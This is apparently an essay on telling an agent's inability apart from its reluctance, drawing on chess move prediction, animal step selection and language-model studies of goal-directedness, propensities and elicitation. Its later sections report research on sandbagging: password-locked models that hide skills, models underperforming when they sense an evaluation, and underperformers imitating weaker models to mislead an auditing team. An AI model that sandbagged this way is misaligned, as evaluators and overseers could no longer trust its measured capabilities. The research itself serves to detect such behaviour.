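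The researchers modeled weak players directly by training a neural network like Leela's to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They made nine versions of this model, called Maia, and trained each on 12 million games from a single rating band. Maia predicts the next move from the current position and the last six moves by each player, without searching ahead. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

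| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

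Each Maia model was most accurate at or near the rating band it was trained on. Maia was also nearly always better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. People's mistakes therefore have patterns that a model can learn, and a baseline that only adds random slips to good play will miss those patterns.

Suppose a player rated 1100 never sacrifices his queen, even when this would win the game. Compared with Stockfish, which would make the sacrifice every time, he seems strongly attached to his queen. But if the 1100 version of Maia gave these sacrifices a probability of 3%, his record would be about what we'd expect at his level. If the 1900 version gave them 60%, the same record from a player rated 1900 would need an explanation.

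However, Maia was trained on the moves of people of a certain strength, so its play reflects their common preferences as well as their limits, and it is not quite an indifferent player. If most players rated 1100 dislike sacrificing their queen even when they can see that it wins, the 1100 version will avoid the sacrifice too, and the observer will mistake a shared dislike for a lack of skill. Comparing a player with Maia therefore shows only how that player differs from typical players of the same strength.

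The original Maia models learned from games between players in the same rating band. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces them with a single model that uses both players' ratings, and it predicts moves better than the 1100 and 1900 versions for nearly all combinations of ratings. Including the opponent in the baseline is useful if, for example, people take fewer risks against stronger players. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats Maia as the state of the art, but notes that it doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. A low probability for the queen sacrifice could mean that players at that level overlook it, or that they see it and choose not to play it.

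### Places an animal could have reached

Ecologists often infer which habitats an animal prefers from a record of its positions, such as tracking-collar data. They can compare the places it used with the rest of the map, but an elk that never visits a meadow 100 km away hasn't necessarily rejected it. Step-selection analysis instead divides the track into steps between consecutive recorded positions and compares each step with a sample of others the animal could have taken from the same starting point.

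Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, describe the animal's next position with a formula that has one part for movement and one for preference. In simplified form,

f(x) = Φ(x)Ψ(x) / ∫ Φ(x′)Ψ(x′) dx′,

where f(x) is the probability density of finding the animal at x next. The movement kernel Φ describes where the animal would go if all habitats were equally attractive, and it depends on things like distance, the direction of the previous step and the terrain. The habitat-selection function Ψ describes how attractive each place is, as if the animal could move anywhere at once. The integral adds up the product over the whole landscape so that the probabilities sum to one. If Ψ is the same everywhere, only Φ is left, and this is the null baseline.

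An indifferent elk might go to a nearby forest in 60% of steps, a nearby meadow in 30% and a distant meadow in 10%. If a real elk finds meadows three times as attractive as forest, tripling the meadow shares gives weights of 60, 90 and 30, so it goes to the three places in 33%, 50% and 17% of steps. It visits the distant meadow more often than the indifferent elk would, which shows that it likes going there. An observer who expected equal visits to all three places would wrongly conclude that it avoids the distant meadow, because it goes there least often.

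The older way of estimating Φ samples the available steps from the steps the animal took, but those steps already reflect its preferences. Animals tend to linger in habitat they like, so they take shorter steps than they would in a uniform landscape. A null animal built from these steps moves too little, so the observer will wrongly treat some places as out of the real animal's reach.

Avgar and colleagues estimate movement and preference together by including the length of each step in the same regression as the habitat. The regression finds the values that best explain why the animal took each step instead of one of the sampled alternatives. In their simulations, animals moved over a grid of hexagonal cells of varying quality, and the researchers kept only every 100th position to mimic a collar that reports occasionally. Including step length raised the estimated strength of habitat selection,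 so preferences had looked weaker when movement was estimated separately. The effect was fairly small and shrank as patches of similar habitat got larger.

Leaving out step length could also make the simulated animals appear to have a preference they didn't have. One common version of the analysis includes the habitat at the end of each step and the average habitat along it. When habitat quality varied from cell to cell with little pattern, the animals appeared in this version to avoid routes through good habitat, although the researchers had programmed them to prefer it. The animals were likely to stop when they reached good habitat, so few recorded steps crossed it and ended somewhere else.

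Joint estimation reduces the error in the movement kernel but doesn't remove it. The estimated average step was longer than the recorded one, as it should be, but still slightly shorter than the animals' true average without preferences. Animals don't walk in straight lines between recorded positions, so the record always understates how far they can move. Some movement estimates were also very imprecise even with a lot of data, and could be wrong by up to 1,000%.

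A landscape feature can affect both parts of the formula. Deep snow slows an animal down, an effect that belongs in Φ, and the animal may also prefer bare ground, a preference that belongs in Ψ. If the observer includes snow only in Ψ, an animal that can't get through the drifts will seem to dislike them. If the observer includes it in both, the data can support one explanation over the other, for example if the animal takes shorter steps in snow but is just as willing to end them there.

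Avgar and colleagues' shortcut works for a few standard distributions of step length, and *Understanding step selection analysis* (2023) extends the approach to others. Palm (2024) used integrated step selection to study how grizzly bears in the southern Canadian Rockies respond to human disturbance, in *Movement models reveal changing grizzly bear habitat use and functional connectivity*.

### How far the three baselines can be trusted

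The darts test is the safest of the three because it measures skill on throws unrelated to the target in question. Maia estimates skill from other people's games, so the observer must assume those people don't share the preference under study. Step selection estimates skill and preference from the same track, so the result depends on how the observer divides the causes between Φ and Ψ. Anything that limits the animal's movement but is missing from Φ can be mistaken for a preference.

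The opposite error is also possible, because Φ describes how far an animal usually goes, not how far it could go. An elk with plenty of food nearby may take short steps all year, although it could easily walk to the next valley. The baseline then treats that valley as practically out of reach, so the elk's lack of interest looks like a lack of ability. Something similar could happen in chess if a player's rating drops because he is lazy about calculating. With the Maia version for his new rating as the baseline, the moves he misses would look like weakness, even if he could have found them with a little more effort.

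All three methods also have trouble with regions that nobody enters. If every elk in a study stays on one side of a river, an ecologist has no crossings from which to estimate how hard the river is to cross. The elk's tracks would look the same whether they couldn't cross or just hated crossing. To tell which, the ecologist would need other evidence, such as how the same animals cope with similar rivers elsewhere.

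## How far do language models fall short of their own measured ability?

About 50 throws at the bullseye are enough to predict what a darts player could score elsewhere on the board if she used all her skill. Everitt and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They tested each model on small tasks, used the results to predict how well it could do on a larger task, and then gave it the larger task. Their measure of how far a model lives up to the prediction is its goal-directedness:

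GD = (E[R<sub>π</sub>] − E[R<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[R<sub>c</sub>] − E[R<sub>0</sub>])

Here E[R<sub>π</sub>] is the model's average result on the larger task, and E[R<sub>0</sub>] is the average result of a policy that picks actions at random. E[R<sub>c</sub>] is the best average result that any policy with the model's capabilities, c, could achieve. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged what the model could do.

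For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, but its measuring skill would allow 16.8 cm, its score is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. It falls 0.5 cm short of the 17 cm average, 0.2 cm because its skill is limited and 0.3 cm because it didn't use all the skill it has.

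### Four building tasks

The models worked in a simple text world. A model typed an action, such as measuring a block or stacking one block on another, and a program returned the result. Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions stated this, and also that the models could measure a block as often as they liked.

The Information Gathering task was to build the tallest two-block tower. A model that measures an 8 cm block and a 7 cm block once each will get them in the wrong order about 17% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each block reduces this to about 3%.

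Everitt and colleagues calculated E[R<sub>c</sub>] with their simulated player, which makes the same errors as the model did when it estimated the heights of single blocks. Each simulation used the block heights from one of the model's real runs, and E[R<sub>c</sub>] is the average true height of the player's towers. E[R<sub>0</sub>] is the average height of towers made of two random blocks from the same run, and E[R<sub>π</sub>] is the average height of the towers that the model actually built.

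In the Cognitive Effort task, the models knew the blocks' heights and had to divide all the blocks into two towers, making the lower tower as high as possible. No quick method is known for large numbers of blocks, but five blocks can form only 15 different pairs of towers. The researchers measured how many arrangements a model could list, how accurately it could judge them, and how reliably it could pick the best one. The simulated player considered as many random arrangements as the model could list, misjudged them by as much as the model did, and made selection errors of the same size.

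The Plan and Execute task also required the models to build the towers. There was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one the model had chosen, and a 20% chance that the program's reply would include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The Combined task was the same except that the models had to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds for each number of blocks. They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the program's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

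### What the models left unused

Most of the models fell short of their predicted results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their capabilities. They still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but by so little that it could have been due to chance. Several models made full use of their capabilities on the Cognitive Effort task.

The score depended on a model's measured building ability as well as its performance on the task. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on it because they built towers about as well in the larger task as they did when building was all they had to do. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than the others on the larger task. Comparing the models with perfect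 play would have missed this difference.

The clearest sign of unused skill was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built towers without doing so. The towers were not the best possible.

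Taking fewer measurements doesn't always mean low effort, though. In another run, the same model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of four blocks. It measured each block once, measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best tower. By concentrating on those two, it needed an average of only 2.5 measurements per block. Everitt and colleagues accept that taking fewer measurements would be reasonable if the models still built the best towers, but most didn't.

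The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something general about a model. Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. They asked the models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and recorded whether the models rebuilt it or gave up. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores were more persistent.

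The researchers also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on the Information Gathering task. They added a sentence to its instructions that either urged it to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than it would have if it had fully used its measuring skill.

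All eight models are now out of date, and it is unclear whether current ones would show the same gap. The closest newer work is Arghal and colleagues' 2026 study of grid navigation, but it mainly compares the model with an optimal policy rather than with an equally skilled player.

### Is combining skills a skill?

The prediction assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can also do the parts together. If combining them takes another skill that the model lacks, the simulated player is more capable than the model, and an observer will mistake the model's inability for a lack of effort.

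*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives an extreme example. It trained small language models on separate operations on strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns the result into 66747328. The models' average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4% when they had to apply two operations in a single call, and between 88.2% and 100% when they applied them in two calls, with the first result written out in between.

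The smallest model scored 100% over two calls and 6.4% in one. Suppose an observer had predicted near-perfect results from the model's separate skills and used Everitt and colleagues' formula. Because random digits would almost never be right, the model's goal-directedness would come out at about 0.06. That score would suggest that the model hardly cared about the task, though there is no reason to think it was holding back.

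Combining skills is also not a single ability that a model either has or lacks. In a later test, the researchers trained skills alongside particular partner skills, and two of the models then combined them with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. When the researchers swapped in newly learned versions of the same partner operations, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although every new version worked at least 90% of the time on its own.

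The block-building models were larger, and they wrote out each result before taking the next step. This is closer to the two-call condition, where combination mostly worked, so the single-call failures are probably weak evidence about the block-building models. Other studies have found milder failures in settings more like the block-building one.

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), a robot controller opened doors in 7 of 7 tests and picked up objects in 28 of 29 when each test began from a carefully chosen starting state. The same skills stalled when each started where the previous one had left off, with objects out of place or the camera at an odd angle. A subtask test can therefore overestimate a skill if its starting conditions are easier than those in the full task.

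*SkillCraft* (2026) tested newer language models on tasks where they could save sequences of tool calls as reusable routines. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79% when it built routines out of other routines, because an error in a low-level routine could break everything that depended on it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet stayed at 96%. Combining skills therefore hurts some models more than others, so an observer can't correct for it by lowering every prediction by the same amount.

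Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on language-model agents and concluded that competence at the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success at the whole. In one travel-planning test they cite, GPT-4 met individual requirements fairly often but produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because a plan has to meet many requirements at once. But the errors also included losing track of the overall task while working on one part of it, and failing to look up information when it was needed.

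Failures like these are hard to classify. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) treats remembering a higher-level goal and checking results as capabilities that can break down. By this account, a model that takes one noisy measurement and moves on is bad at checking, whereas by Everitt and colleagues' account it could check properly but doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues have two replies to the objection. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to approach the larger tasks, such as measuring the blocks before comparing ways to stack them. On three of the four tasks, though, all the models needed a nudge to reliably understand that their first arrangement might not be the best.

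The other reply concerns the length of the conversation, since language models often get worse as the text they have to work with grows, and larger tasks produce more text. The researchers therefore led the three Gemini models through the parts of a task in one continuous conversation, asking for the height of the first block, then the second, and so on, and finally for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, and often about as well as on the separate subtasks. But Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse in longer conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks.

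This makes it unlikely that long conversations explain most of the gap for the Gemini models. The other five models didn't take this test. It also doesn't show whether the models lacked a skill, because when the researchers asked for one height at a time, they also took over keeping track of the task. Asking this way would improve the results of a model that is bad at managing several subtasks, and also those of a model that puts more effort into a measurement when asked for it directly.

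The encouraging prompt provides some evidence about effort. It didn't teach Gemini 2.0 Flash anything, so the part of the gap it closed was unused ability. The rest of the gap might be ability that the prompt didn't bring out, or a real difficulty with larger tasks.

An observer who only wants to know whether a model avoids a particular region may not need to know why the model falls short of its measured ability. If the model falls short by a similar amount on comparable tasks that don't involve the region, the null baseline can include the whole shortfall, whatever its cause. Any further shortfall on tasks that involve the region would need an explanation.

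### Effort in the small tasks

The score also relies on the subtasks to show what a model can do, but the subtasks take effort too. A model could measure a block 100 times and get very close to its true height. In one published transcript, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the readings, and gave an answer about 0.2 cm too low. The recorded error reflects how many measurements the model chose to take as well as how well it can measure.

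Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this subtask as an indicator of goal-directedness. It ranks the models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash, in much the same order as the main score does. So a model that makes little effort in the subtask gets a low prediction for the larger task, and can meet it without trying hard. A score of 1 on the measuring tasks means only that the model was as careful in the larger task as in the subtask.

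They assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, and argue that their results support this. If small tasks needed just as much, they say, there would have been no gap between the models' measured ability and their performance, or the longer conversations would have explained it. This is a reasonable argument that small tasks need less motivation, but it doesn't show that they need none. Putting less effort into the subtasks would make the models look more goal-directed than they are, so it can't explain why they fell short of their measured ability.

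The effect of leaving out unfinished runs is harder to predict. The researchers excluded runs that a model hadn't finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such runs were occasional with the smaller models and rare with the newer ones. If a model lost track of the larger task and never finished, leaving out the run makes it look more goal-directed than it was. If this happened in a subtask, leaving it out makes the model look more capable, which raises the prediction and lowers the score. Some runs of the height subtask also went on for a long time because weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, which looks like persistence but may just be a habit.

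Training for brevity could also explain the gap. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish tasks quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. For example, a model that tended to finish within about a dozen steps could spend nearly all of them measuring if it had only one block to report on. With five blocks and a tower to build, it could measure each block only twice. It would measure each block fewer times in the larger task even though its attitude to measuring hadn't changed.

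They reply that people and animals also trade off their explicit goals against background goals such as saving energy, and that it is still useful to know how strongly a model pursues the goal it has been given. This is fair, since the score is only meant to measure pursuit of the goal in the prompt. But an observer who wants to know what a model prefers can't tell from a low score whether the model is indifferent to tall towers, dislikes measuring, or tends to finish early.

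### Measuring ability and tendency together

Everitt and colleagues' method needs tasks that divide neatly into parts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take a different approach that describes capabilities and propensities with the same kind of curve. They start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of getting a question right depends on the test-taker's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

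P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

The number a measures how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases. More ability never lowers the chance of success in this model, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, someone might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average value, at $15, but a very cautious person will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500.

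Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit b<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit b<sub>u</sub>, and let θ stand for the strength of the propensity:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b<sub>l</sub>)) × σ(a(b<sub>u</sub> − θ))

The first curve rises as the propensity becomes strong enough, and the second falls as it becomes too strong. The factor A makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The curves are steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance stays close to 50% at the limits. If the upper limit is infinitely high, only the rising curve is left, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

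In the gambling example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a base slope of 1, a model with a risk aversion of −1 chooses correctly every time. The rate falls to about 90% at a risk aversion of 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

The researchers wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions to estimate each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They made the questions easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect a propensity and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated each question's band from written guidelines. The researchers then tested twelve models with no special instructions and with seven prompts, which requested tendencies ranging from strong in one direction to strong in the other. For each set of answers, they found the value of θ that best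 explained it.

In most cases the estimates followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Llama 3.2 was an exception. Its estimated ultracrepidarianism stayed negative even when prompts told it to give opinions on things it didn't know about. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say the model may have been unable to follow the prompt or may have resisted it. They couldn't tell inability from disinclination here, even with questions that almost any model could answer.

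They then tested whether propensities help to predict a model's mistakes. They used 360 questions about short texts. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the texts, and the correct response to those was to say so. A classifier predicted which questions a model would get right, using either each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability or those demands together with the propensities the question called for. The table shows the average AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5.

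| Prompted level of ultracrepidarianism | Abilities only | Abilities and ultracrepidarianism | Abilities and all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The improvement was small, even though the researchers had chosen questions where this propensity should matter. On six existing tests not designed with propensities in mind, adding propensities made no significant difference when the classifier had trained on questions from the same tests (an average gain of 0.0015). When it predicted results on a test it hadn't seen, the average gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. Propensities may therefore be most useful for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but these gains are too small to show that the method can reliably explain individual failures.

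The method also doesn't yet estimate a model's ability and propensity from the same failures. It estimates propensity from questions where ability shouldn't matter, and combines the two only in the classifier. On a hard question, the success rate gives only the product of the model's chance of finding the answer and its chance of giving it once found, just as sales gave only the product of the chances of noticing the peanuts and choosing them. To separate these chances, the observer would need questions that vary in both difficulty and the propensity they call for.

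*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the approach to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and the need for achievement, which seem relevant to how hard a model works. GPT-4o wrote its 8,376 questions to fit particular bands. In one example from its guidelines, an agent has to process a large dataset and can either finish in one hour on a shared computer cluster or work alone for five hours, miss a deadline and lose $500. An agent with a mild preference for independence should still choose the cluster, but one with a stronger preference won't.

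GPT-5.1 then assigned each question a band without seeing the intended one. Its band matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checks whether the questions fit the guidelines. The battery's creators have not yet used the battery to measure any model. The guidelines define each band for a decision-maker with no relevant limits on its ability, so someone who gives the questions to a weak model would first have to check that the model understands them.

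### Reports, choices and output

Another way to find out whether a model is willing to do a task is to ask it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with what they did. The study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two smaller open models on 1,305 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion.

For each task, the researchers asked a model to rate its motivation from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they offered it pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and do it, but stopped it before it began. They also had models carry out the tasks and recorded the length of each response. Another language model graded the responses for quality, effort and several other features.

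The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the researchers asked twice. They also predicted choices, since when a model chose the same task from a pair both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The link with output was weaker. Ratings had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.41 with the overall grade, 0.31 to 0.44 with the grade for effort, and only 0.18 to 0.30 with response length. Ratings, choices and output agreed in direction, but ratings explained less than a fifth of the variation in the grades.

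Even that modest agreement may partly reflect ability. The tasks included some that a language model can't do, such as physical actions, and a model could rate these low and do badly on them without being unwilling. When Nahum and colleagues asked for the reasons behind the ratings, they found two related factors, one combining interest, challenge and value, and the other combining mastery with a lack of fear. The reasons given for low ratings included tedium, but also illegality and the model's inability to do the task.

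The ratings may also reflect what people tend to write about motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the answers about humans and at 0.39 with the answers about AI systems. For example, the models gave high ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do but many people would enjoy.

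Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence before each task. Some sentences promised $1,000, threatened a punishment or offered encouragement, while others said the task was pointless or probably too difficult for the model. The motivating sentences raised the ratings, and models were more likely to choose a task that came with a promised reward or a threat. But these sentences had mixed effects on the models' effort and the quality of their work. The discouraging sentences lowered the ratings and reliably made the responses shorter and worse.

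The two kinds of sentence might have different effects because the models were already working about as hard as they could, or because more effort doesn't always help. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a large comparison of agents in which higher reasoning-effort settings lowered accuracy in most runs. Promised money may also be a weak incentive for a model that can't spend it, although the promise did affect which tasks the models chose. One of the discouraging sentences said there was no point in trying hard, so a model that did less may simply have been following instructions.

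Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits of language models may be a lack of effort. They show that discouraging prompts can make a model perform below its ability, but not that it was underperforming without such prompts. Testing that would require a separate estimate of what each model could achieve on each task, as Everitt and colleagues had for the towers.

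## How can an elicitation gap make a weak preference look like a hard limit?

An estimate of what a model could achieve has to come from a test. If a model solves 60 problems out of 100 without guessing, it might solve more with a better prompt, a calculator or a stronger reason to try, so its score is only a lower bound on its capability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the two.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give good answers across a representative set of inputs. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the skill. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody has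 tried might elicit it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have sometimes elicited new capabilities from models long after their release.

### From a low score to a missing preference

In the exit game, the stronger program opened 95% of doors but reached the far exit in 8 of 200 runs (4%). The rate for an equally skilled, indifferent program that ignored its chances of failing was 38.7%.

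Now suppose the program takes little care over the practice doors and opens only 60% of them. The observer uses 60% in the null, which then predicts arrivals in 3.9% of runs. The program's 4% matches this almost exactly, so the observer reports no sign of dislike, even though the program behaved the same way in the game as before.

| Practice doors opened | Predicted arrivals if indifferent | Chance of 8 or fewer arrivals in 200 runs |
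|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38.7% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 16.4% | under 0.001% |
| 70% | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 65% | 5.8% | 17% |
| 60% | 3.9% | 62% |

The dislike in this example is strong enough to show up even in a fairly bad test. It would still show up if the program opened 70% of the practice doors, but not if it opened 65%. A weaker dislike would stop showing up at a higher percentage.

An underestimate of skill can hide a dislike or create the false appearance of a liking, but it can't create the false appearance of a dislike. For example, an indifferent program that opened 95% of doors in the game but only 60% in the test would reach the far exit ten times as often as predicted, and would seem to prefer it.

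### The test depends on willingness too

An observer needs to know what an agent can do before reading the absence of a behavior as dislike. But the observer can't learn this from a test score without knowing that the agent was willing to do well on the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes this problem for sandbagging, which is hard to detect because we have to measure it against a capability we may not know.

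Practice doors that lead nowhere largely avoid this problem, but an equivalent for a language model is often harder to find. Suppose we want to know whether a model stays out of computer systems because it can't break into them or because it doesn't want to. A realistic test of its ability asks it to break into one. If it is reluctant, the reluctance will lower its score and therefore the null, and the observer will attribute its good behaviour to a lack of skill.

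The test may also give a model a motive to underperform that is absent elsewhere. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can underperform when given cues about an evaluation's consequences, even without being trained to deceive. A model might then look less capable in the test than it is in ordinary use.

A model can score below its ability without intending to. It may not recognize what the task requires or, as with the block measurements, may take less care than it could. The effect on the null is the same as when a model underperforms deliberately, so an observer has to consider the gap in both cases.

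### A small chance of giving up at every step

On a long task, mild reluctance can look like total incapacity. Suppose a program can do every step of a 20-step task perfectly but sometimes gives up. If it has a 10% chance of giving up at each step, it finishes 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12%, of its runs. If the chance is 30%, it finishes 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or 0.08%. At that rate, it would have a 92% chance of never finishing in a test of 100 runs. An observer who saw only the final results would probably conclude that the program couldn't do the task.

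A slight dislike is enough to produce this result. In the noisy-choice model with β = 5, a program that gives up at 10% of steps values going on 0.44 more than stopping, and one that gives up at 30% of steps values it 0.17 more. Both prefer going on, but the extra dislike of 0.27 per step reduces the number of finished runs by a factor of about 150. This calculation treats each step as a separate choice, and a program that looked ahead to a large reward at the end might give up less often.

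The completion rate doesn't show whether the program gave up or failed. A program with perfect skill that gives up at 10% of steps finishes as often as one that never gives up but makes a fatal mistake at 10% of steps. If the observer assumes that every unfinished run was a failure of skill, the null will count the program's reluctance as inability. For a region that can be reached only by finishing the task, a null based on a 0.08% completion rate predicts almost no visits, so their rarity gives the observer no evidence of a preference.

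A record of the separate steps would help distinguish inability from disinclination. In 100 runs, the program that gives up at 30% of steps would complete about 233 steps without a mistake, which would be hard to explain if it couldn't do the early steps. But it would complete ten steps in only about three of those runs, so the record would provide very little evidence about whether it could do the second half of the task.

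Elicitation can also have a misleadingly large effect. Suppose a more encouraging prompt reduces the program's chance of giving up at each step of a long task from 30% to 10%. The program goes from finishing almost no runs to finishing one in eight. The prompt has only made the program a little more persistent, but it could easily seem to have supplied a missing skill.

### Models with a known hidden skill

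It is hard to check whether elicitation has worked without knowing how capable the model is. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by making password-locked models, which they trained to do well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. They used the score with the password to measure what a model could do, then tried to bring out the same performance without it.

The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and tested them on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The main method was fine-tuning, which here meant briefly training the models further on demonstrations of good answers. On the tasks that required longer answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice exam required a few hundred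 demonstrations.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When a weaker model supplied the demonstrations, the locked model did better than that model but often much worse than it did with the password, however many demonstrations it saw. So if a model is more skilled than its examiners, even their best examples may bring out only part of what it can do.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes replace good demonstrations when there are none but someone can recognize a correct answer. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code explanation. It worked much worse in mathematics when the locked model was very weak at the start, because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from.

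Reluctance can cause the same problem. A program that finishes 12% of its runs would succeed about 78 times in a round of 640 attempts, which leaves plenty of successes to reinforce. A program that finishes 0.08% would succeed about once every two rounds, so nearly all of the 64 "best" runs would be failures. Reinforcement learning might then fail to bring out the skill, and the observer could take this as further evidence that the program lacks it.

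Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their results are less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate concealment. They trained the models to perform well with the password, so the good answers were probably easier to bring out than a skill a model has never used in that way. In a separate experiment, very small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those that learned it later.

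### An auditing game

A password-locked model's makers know what it can do, but an evaluator has to work that out without the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could do this. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless given a password. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not underperform, but the red team had given them odd features that might arouse suspicion. A blue team, which didn't know which models were which, had to identify the underperformers.

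The blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but was not allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar fit for release. In the next phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but lost confidence in its correct judgement of Oak, so it finished with two out of five. The rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, and five models are too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed.

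Prompting was particularly misleading because some of the harmless models improved as much as the underperforming ones, or more, and even apparently irrelevant text in the prompt could raise their scores. Comparison with a weaker reference model can also fail, because an underperforming model can imitate a weaker one.

Evaluators can also err in the other direction, as the blue team did with Yew. Yew was a copy of the small reference model, padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared to have 73 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. The team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when Yew performed no better than the small one. In effect, they compared Yew with a baseline that was too capable and mistook its inability for concealment.

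Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in both underperforming models. The blue team saw this with Cedar, but ran out of time to try it on the computer-security puzzles where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

But the method also raised the scores of models that weren't holding anything back. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team still believed it was underperforming there. The reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Removing underperformance was therefore easier than detecting it. Training every model and using the new scores is enough to get a better estimate of capability, but explaining why the old scores were low also requires explaining the gains in the harmless models.

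### What a rise in the score shows

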